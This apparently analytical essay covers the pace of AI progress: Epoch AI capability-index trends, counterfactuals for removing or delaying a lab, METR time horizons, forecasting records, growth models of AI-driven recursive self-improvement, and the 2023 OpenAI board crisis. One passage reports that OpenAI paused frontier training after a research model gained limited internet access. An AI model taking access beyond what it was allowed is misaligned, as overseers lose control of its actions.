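| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | about 167 | 174 |

This line is only an illustration; Epoch AI's own regression uses all 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line's close match with models up to Claude Fable 5 is partly expected, because its rate of 14 points a year comes from these same models. Only Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, tests the line on new data. It scored about 7 points above the line, or roughly six months ahead.

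Epoch AI's regression gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range. Rescoring may explain part of the excess, because Epoch AI re-estimates scores as results come in, and recent scores have drifted upwards. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Fable 5 in June, which had become 162.5 by September. Lee reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which had become 169 by November.

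Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), but this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. If Fable 5.2's score is two or three points higher than it would have been under the September version of the index, the model is about four months ahead of the line instead of six. Epoch AI cautions that Fable 5.2 is just one data point.

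### Removing a laboratory

Removing a company's models from Epoch AI's table of scores shows how the frontier would change without them. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the frontier stood at 162.5. Without any Anthropic model it would have been 161.7, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The difference of 0.8 points is about three weeks of progress and well within the uncertainty of the two scores.

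At the end of May, when OpenAI still led, deleting every OpenAI model would have lowered the frontier by 4 points, or about 15 weeks of progress, to the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Deleting both companies' models on 9 June would have lowered it by 7.9 points, or nearly seven months of progress, to the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Delaying a company's release affects the capability frontier less than removing the company altogether. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. If both had come three months late and everyone else had kept to schedule, the frontier would have stayed at GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 158.6, which is 3.2 points below its actual level. Fable 5's release on 9 June would have closed that gap less than seven weeks into the three-month delay.

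The capability frontier damps the effect of one laboratory slipping or pausing because it is a maximum, like the record for the largest data centre. Suppose the best models of five companies scatter around a common trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, slightly less than the actual spread among the top five at the end of May. On average, the leader is then about 3.5 points above the trend and the runner-up 1.5 points above it. Losing the leader lowers the frontier by 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress. Losing a company picked at random lowers it by only 0.4 points on average, or about ten days, because four times out of five that company is not the leader. With only two companies, losing the leader would lower the frontier by 3.4 points.

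If a shortage of chips set all five companies back by 3 points, however, the maximum would fall by 3 points too.

A single index can also hide a company's importance in one field. Lee reports separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Removing OpenAI at that point would have lowered the record in mathematics but not the one in software engineering.

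### How fast rivals copied reasoning models

Deleting a company from the table leaves its rivals' scores unchanged, as if they had learned nothing from it. In fact they copy one another, and reasoning models came first from a single laboratory. The same table shows how long OpenAI's advantage lasted:

| Date | Best OpenAI model | Best other model | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 6.6 |
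| 17 December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | 7.5 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2025 | o1, 142.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 0.9 |
| 31 March 2025 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | −2.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 arrived four months after o1-preview and scored 4 points higher on the index. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes R1 as matching o1, although the index puts it 3 points lower. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, came out less than four weeks before R1 and scored 133.1, so the new method probably added about 6 points. By the end of March, OpenAI had lost the lead that reasoning had given it, and Google was ahead.

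If OpenAI had never existed, its rivals would have had no o1 to copy, so the frontier might have fallen much further than the deletion test in the table suggests. But OpenAI's researchers and chips would have gone to other companies, which might have found the method themselves.

The effect of a late discovery is easier to estimate than its probability. Suppose every laboratory's rate of progress had risen from 6 to 14 points a year three months later than it did. The frontier would have advanced 8 points a year more slowly for those three months and, if nothing made up the loss, would have stayed 2 points lower, or about seven weeks behind. A late idea can have this lasting effect because every laboratory has to wait for it, whereas a late model does not when a rival's model is ready to replace it.

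### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August, it announced that it would halt some reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

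OpenAI's later releases did not fall below the trend. By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Epoch AI. The trend stood at about 165 on 1 September, based on data that did not include Astra, and had reached 167 by 23 October. Astra's first score of 166 was therefore about on the trend, and its revised score of 169 was above it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top in mid-November, which puts Astra about 6 points above Epoch AI's regression line. Astra also came first on GDPx, a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call the model bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

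This is weak evidence that the pauses didn't delay progress, because the test could hardly have detected a delay. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had never made up any of that time, its next model would have scored just under one point lower, and a typical score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. In November, a model would have had to be about three months late to fall from the trend to the bottom of Epoch AI's prediction interval.

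OpenAI's loss may also have been limited because the August pause covered only some reinforcement learning, and the company may have finished much of the training for its autumn models before September. Any loss could still appear in models that were at an earlier stage. In response to the September incident, OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If that change slows its research, the slowdown will continue even though the pause is over.

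The pause may have had a larger effect on who held the record than on the level of the frontier. Epoch AI's newsletter named Fable 5.2 the new leader on 11 November, and on 17 November Epoch AI reported a tie with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the September pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by its full 11 days, OpenAI might have set the record first without it. The level of the frontier in late November would have been almost the same either way.

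The other laboratories kept working during both pauses. If all laboratories paused at once, as several AI leaders called for in 2026, no rival would advance the frontier. Three months without progress would leave the frontier 3.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and it would stay that much lower unless progress later sped up.

### The change of slope

The straight line has fit the scores well since September 2024, but a line fitted to earlier models would have predicted scores that were too low. Extending the older trend from September 2024 gives about 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and 144 for June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 162.5. The June 2026 error of nearly 19 points equals about three years of progress at the old rate.

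Two Epoch AI analyses date the change differently. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI extended that analysis back to December 2021 using very uncertain early scores. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead found that the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and growth two to three times as fast.

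The jump may account for much of the disagreement. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the older line on 12 September 2024. A single line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to reach the higher scores. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the older one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A date from such a fit is therefore weak evidence of when the cause appeared.

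To choose between the possible shapes, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the next six months of scores. The candidates ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Two separate lines did best overall, but on each measure several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well. These curves are all close together over the past data but diverge over the next few years, so a forecaster cannot tell from the record alone whether the slope has changed once or is still changing.

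The acceleration may not be general either. It appeared in the ECI, in an index of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. An index built from WeirdML showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of older models, so a real change might not show up.

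The steady line since 2024 also hides changes at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. The scores broadly support this. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 a year until June 2026. The frontier still kept to its line because OpenAI held the record for most of that period.

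The same pattern appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes all developers. If Anthropic keeps its lead and its pace, the frontier will come to advance at Anthropic's rate. Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of this.

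### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It records how long people take over each task in a large set, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For any other success rate p, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

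Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a 90% horizon of nine minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore much longer than the tasks one could rely on the model to finish.

Horizons grow exponentially. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months, or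 grow tenfold each year. GPT-5's result roughly supports this rate. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about four doublings short of Astra's 40 hours, and the two models came out about 14 months apart. The comparison is loose because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

At that pace, a three-month delay shortens a laboratory's horizon by a factor of 1.8. But how hard it is to multiply the horizon by a given factor depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model that improved steadily would appear to jump ahead as its horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. This effect cannot explain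 the fast growth since GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was already far beyond 30 minutes.

The results also depend on the kind of task. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong found a similar gap for the ECI. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2 on those tasks, though the two have nearly the same ECI score.

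### How forecasters have done

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster in 2025 than it did. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, would reach 85% by the end of August. A commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, which was about half the predicted gain.

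ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, checked his own expectations in August 2025. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes was 1.8 doublings short. Horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, so progress was about eight months behind the fast case. It was still about 50% faster than the historical rate.

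*AI in 2025* points out that the laboratories clustered around the same level. On 24 November 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within 3.1 points of one another, or less than three months of progress. *AI 2027* had expected the leading laboratory to start pulling away from the others by late 2025, because its better data and ideas would compound.

Forecasts of a slowdown have been no more accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's update early in 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. In November 2026 time horizons were still growing tenfold a year, though the forecast runs through 2027.

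Panels that made their forecasts before reasoning models existed were much too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated scores on several benchmarks, though the experts again came closer.

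A gold medal depends on reaching a threshold, so an error about the rate of progress becomes an error about the date. Suppose an achievement requires a model 20 points above today's best. At 6 points a year it is more than three years away, and at 14 it is less than a year and a half. A forecaster who is sure that the old rate of 6 will continue will be confident that it won't happen within two years. If the rate then rises as it did in 2024, that forecast will be wrong, however accurately the forecaster measured the starting point.

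## AI that speeds up AI research

AI could raise the rate of progress again, because it now does part of the research that produces the next models. Economists describe this feedback with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain innovation in ordinary industries. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Jones's model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

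Let S be software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a new method halves the computing power, S doubles. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so S grew about 2.5-fold a year by that measure. Let R be research effort, which combines the researchers' work with the computing power they use for experiments. Then

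growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, R grows with hiring and budgets. The growth rate of S settles at the point where R^λ rises exactly as fast as S^β, which gives

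growth rate of S = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to research, or roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Any positive r gives steady growth here, but a lower r makes it slower.

With human researchers, the model damps lucky finds. If β is 1, the absolute amount of efficiency that a given effort adds each month doesn't depend on S. The gain from a discovery that raises efficiency by 12% therefore stays the same size, and is only 4% of the total once efficiency has tripled.

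### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that R rises in proportion to S because better software provides more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with S gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(β(r−1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. When r is below 1, growth slows down. With β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

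| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for twenty doublings, compared with the first | If the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 7.2 | 3.6 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 11 | 5.6 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 20 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 42 | 21 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 101 | 50 years |

Twenty doublings are a millionfold improvement. With r at 1.2, the formula gives an infinite improvement after 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. The formula must fail before then, because an infinite improvement would mean training a model with no computing power.

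If efficiency doubles every six months at first, the discovery that raises it by 12% is equivalent to about a month's progress, and the developer reaches every later level a month sooner, whatever the value of r. But a month's lead produces a larger efficiency gap when growth is faster. After ten doublings, being a month ahead means about 57% higher efficiency if r is 1.2, and only 3% higher if r is 0.8. The loop therefore amplifies the difference, measured as a ratio, when r is above 1, damps it when r is below 1, and leaves it unchanged when r is exactly 1.

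*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* compares the threshold for self-amplifying AI progress to the one in epidemics, where an outbreak grows only if each case causes more than one new case. On this view, progress becomes self-amplifying when AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvements, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

The contrast in the table reflects uncertainty about the value of r, which is one of the system's rules. This differs from chaos in pinball, where the rules are fully known and the uncertainty is in where the ball starts. Better measurement therefore helps more here than it does in pinball. Near r = 1, an error of 0.1 in r changes the time for twenty doublings by about a factor of two, and an error of 0.05 changes it by a factor of about 1.4. Estimates of r are far less precise than that.

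### Estimates of r

The usual method estimates r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the boundary between damping and amplifying.

Other published estimates of efficiency growth in frontier models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, these would imply values of r from 0.8 to 2.1, which fall on either side of 1. If efficiency tripled each year but effort only doubled, r would be 1.6. The estimates differ partly because the lowest covers only the first stage of training, while the highest covers the whole development process. Laboratories also don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, so outsiders can only guess how fast research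 effort has grown.

Earlier studies reached a firmer conclusion about β. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at the research organisation Forethought (2025) examined the history of software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies found that better software does not make further improvements easy enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Any acceleration has to come through AI's help with research.

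That help may not be proportional to S, although the simple loop assumes it is. Cunningham and colleagues split the link into two steps, from efficiency to a model's ECI score and from that score to research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

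They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Anthropic engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, had found no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, the loop would have only about 0.6 of the strength it needs and would damp differences.

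The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which makes the loop look stronger than it was. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably added more than the first. If the gain had risen steadily from 3% to 15% a point, the average would still be 9% and the loop would have just reached the boundary. Two of the economists wrote for METR (2026) that this link, from an AI model's capability to the rate of algorithmic progress, is the most uncertain in the model.

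### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with a new idea usually has to train models to find out whether it works. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training runs of its products and the rest for experiments and other work. If AI supplied a thousand times as much thinking and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new ideas might have to wait to be tested.

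How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research effort, with labour L and experimental computing power E equally important, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. A thousandfold increase in L with E fixed then has very different effects:

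| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed, so the loop eventually stalls even if r is above 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

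Better algorithms may relieve the shortage because they reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency triples, the same chips can train three times as many models of a given quality. The relief is smaller if researchers learn the most from experiments at the scale of the newest models, because those models keep growing.

A similar dispute concerns the final training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was faster at large scale, 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold for small models. If new algorithms help only with more computing power, a burst of discoveries on a fixed number of chips would achieve little at first. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and might find other kinds if they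 had to. Past data can't settle this because the number of chips has never stopped growing.

Even with enough chips, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by nearly half, then stops falling until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and least in designing new kinds of network.

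Revenue from more capable AI can also buy more chips, which would raise the limit set by compute. But data centres take so long to build that this loop is much slower than one that runs through software alone. The compute argument is therefore weaker against an acceleration that lasts several years than against one that lasts only months.

### The speedup at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most direct measurement so far. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

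METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thinks causes other than AI were more important in late 2025.

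Much of the public evidence is a 1.9-fold speedup in the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen about 29 a year since. Globaia gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup. Lorica gives a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, for different ways of analysing the benchmarks.

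The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7. Including the unreleased models makes it harder to argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace, which one could argue from the public models alone.

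Outsiders cannot check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It reported no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though its view of them changed several times during the investigation. This finding is evidence against an imminent compute limit, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

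This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold, and a measurement with a range from 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether the true value is above or below it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a public document in August that the speedup had not yet reached 2. In a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

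### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

1. Progress in capability comes from better software and more training compute. If the two contribute equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
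2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required speedup grows with time. Cotra's guess for the autumn of 2026 is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But the calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, the second step involves cubing instead of squaring, and the required speedup is 8 to 27 times even before the third step.

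Other measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers are much lower, although most are from earlier in the year. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A METR note from July is based on the fact that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The increase may be partly due to engineers spending more time on coding because AI made it faster. Under standard economic assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the resulting speedup for researchers is above 2 times, though others at METR disagree. For example, if coding had been half of the work, the speedup would be about the square root of eight, or 2.8 times.

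A controlled trial would be better evidence than a survey, but trials have become difficult to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. When METR repeated the experiment, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least. METR (2026) therefore considers the new data unreliable, but thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier.

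### What a doubled pace shows about r

In the growth model, anything that multiplies research effort immediately raises the growth rate, whatever the value of r. The values of r and β affect what happens afterwards.

Suppose AI gave researchers a one-time boost that doubled the pace of software progress. If β is 1 and efficiency had been tripling each year, the pace would fall back to about 1.2 times the old rate within a year, because the remaining improvements would be harder to find. To keep the pace at twice the old rate, the exponential growth rate of research effort would have to double. If effort had been tripling each year, it would have to grow ninefold each year, so AI's contribution would have to triple every year.

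A pace that stayed doubled for a full year would therefore suggest that AI's help had kept growing. It would not show that r is above 1, because the pace could also hold steady with r below 1 if outside inputs, such as the computing power for running AI researchers, grew fast enough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Calculating r would require subtracting the effect of such outside inputs, and nobody has published the figures needed to do that.

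There are also too few data points since October 2025 to distinguish a steady new pace from a jump or a rising curve. Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in capability in spring 2026, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI. One large human discovery early in the period would make the later slope look steeper than it was.

AI also doesn't yet do all the research, as it would in the closed loop. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. According to Globaia, the share of work that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and no part was fully automated. R is therefore far from proportional to S, but it may depend more on S each month, so a low estimate of the loop's strength from the past year could soon be out of date.

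### The AI 2027 forecasts

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed shape of progress. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

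One of the models behind the scenario extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in a critique that the forecasters had little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the result.

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and an AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, to replace human programmers. Reaching that horizon requires 11 doublings.

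| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Extra time if the horizon starts 1,000 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | 8 months |
| the same time | 44 months | 40 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 74 months | 182 months |

On the accelerating curve, a forecaster could be wrong about current AI ability by a factor of 1,000 and the forecast date would barely move, because all the doublings together take at most 40 months, ten times as long as the first. The date is much more sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

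The forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but kept the possibility of acceleration. They reasonably argued that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must steepen at some point. This doesn't show when it would steepen, or by how much per doubling. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that disagreement over this question could lead to vastly different predictions. They added methods that use programmers' productivity and AI companies' revenue instead of time horizons.

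Their forecasts had meanwhile moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the changed inputs. Based on new measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens a forecast of ten equal doublings by 15 months. He also cut the horizon that an automated coder needs,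 at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, a judgement based on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

METR's report caused a larger revision in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

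They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though they call their search for the model's error highly preliminary.

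Other forecasters had also expected less. In METR's August 2025 pilot study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute (software efficiency combined with training compute) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is well below METR's central estimate, but not well below the lower end of METR's range.

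The large revision in November therefore rests on a measurement that fits several forecasts. If the speedup was a single jump and the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the forecasters' model gives four to five years of progress. Globaia cites a third interpretation from writers at the publication Scheme, who expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if the jump came from one larger training run and the lasting speedup is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

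## Competition between laboratories

The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Competition between laboratories largely determines whether anyone will. An event can change how hard the laboratories compete, which of them leads, or what norms they follow, such as how much testing a model needs before release. These three can change separately, and a change in one may last for years while another returns to normal within a week.

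### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, under a structure meant to keep investors from taking over. A majority of the directors could remove any other director without warning. Four of the six used that power to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, because they thought he had not been consistently candid with them.

| November 2023 | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman on a video call. Greg Brockman, the president, resigns in support of him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
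| Saturday 18 | Investors press for Altman's return. The directors agree in principle to resign, but miss the deadline. |
| Sunday 19 | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices. The board instead appoints Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. |
| Monday 20 | Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, hires Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. |
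| Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 | Altman returns as chief executive under a new board. |

OpenAI's leadership, funding and products soon returned to their former course. Brockman came back with Altman. A share sale that valued the company at $86 billion went ahead, and its online store for custom chatbots opened in January instead of November. Three years later Altman still runs the company, which has revenue of about $50 billion a year.

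OpenAI's staff damped the effect of the dismissal. The board could not make them stay, and Microsoft had offered them jobs at matching salaries. Each signature on the letter also made the next one safer, because it meant that more colleagues were likely to move to Microsoft and fewer to remain at OpenAI. Support for Altman therefore amplified itself among the employees until the board could not sustain the dismissal. Many of them also had money at stake in the share sale. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed the letter and apologised.

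This fast recovery does not prove that Altman's return was inevitable. That weekend the board also approached Anthropic about a possible merger, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Altman's leadership of the researchers was more secure than the company itself, because if the employees had carried out their threat, he would still have led most of them, but Microsoft would have owned their work.

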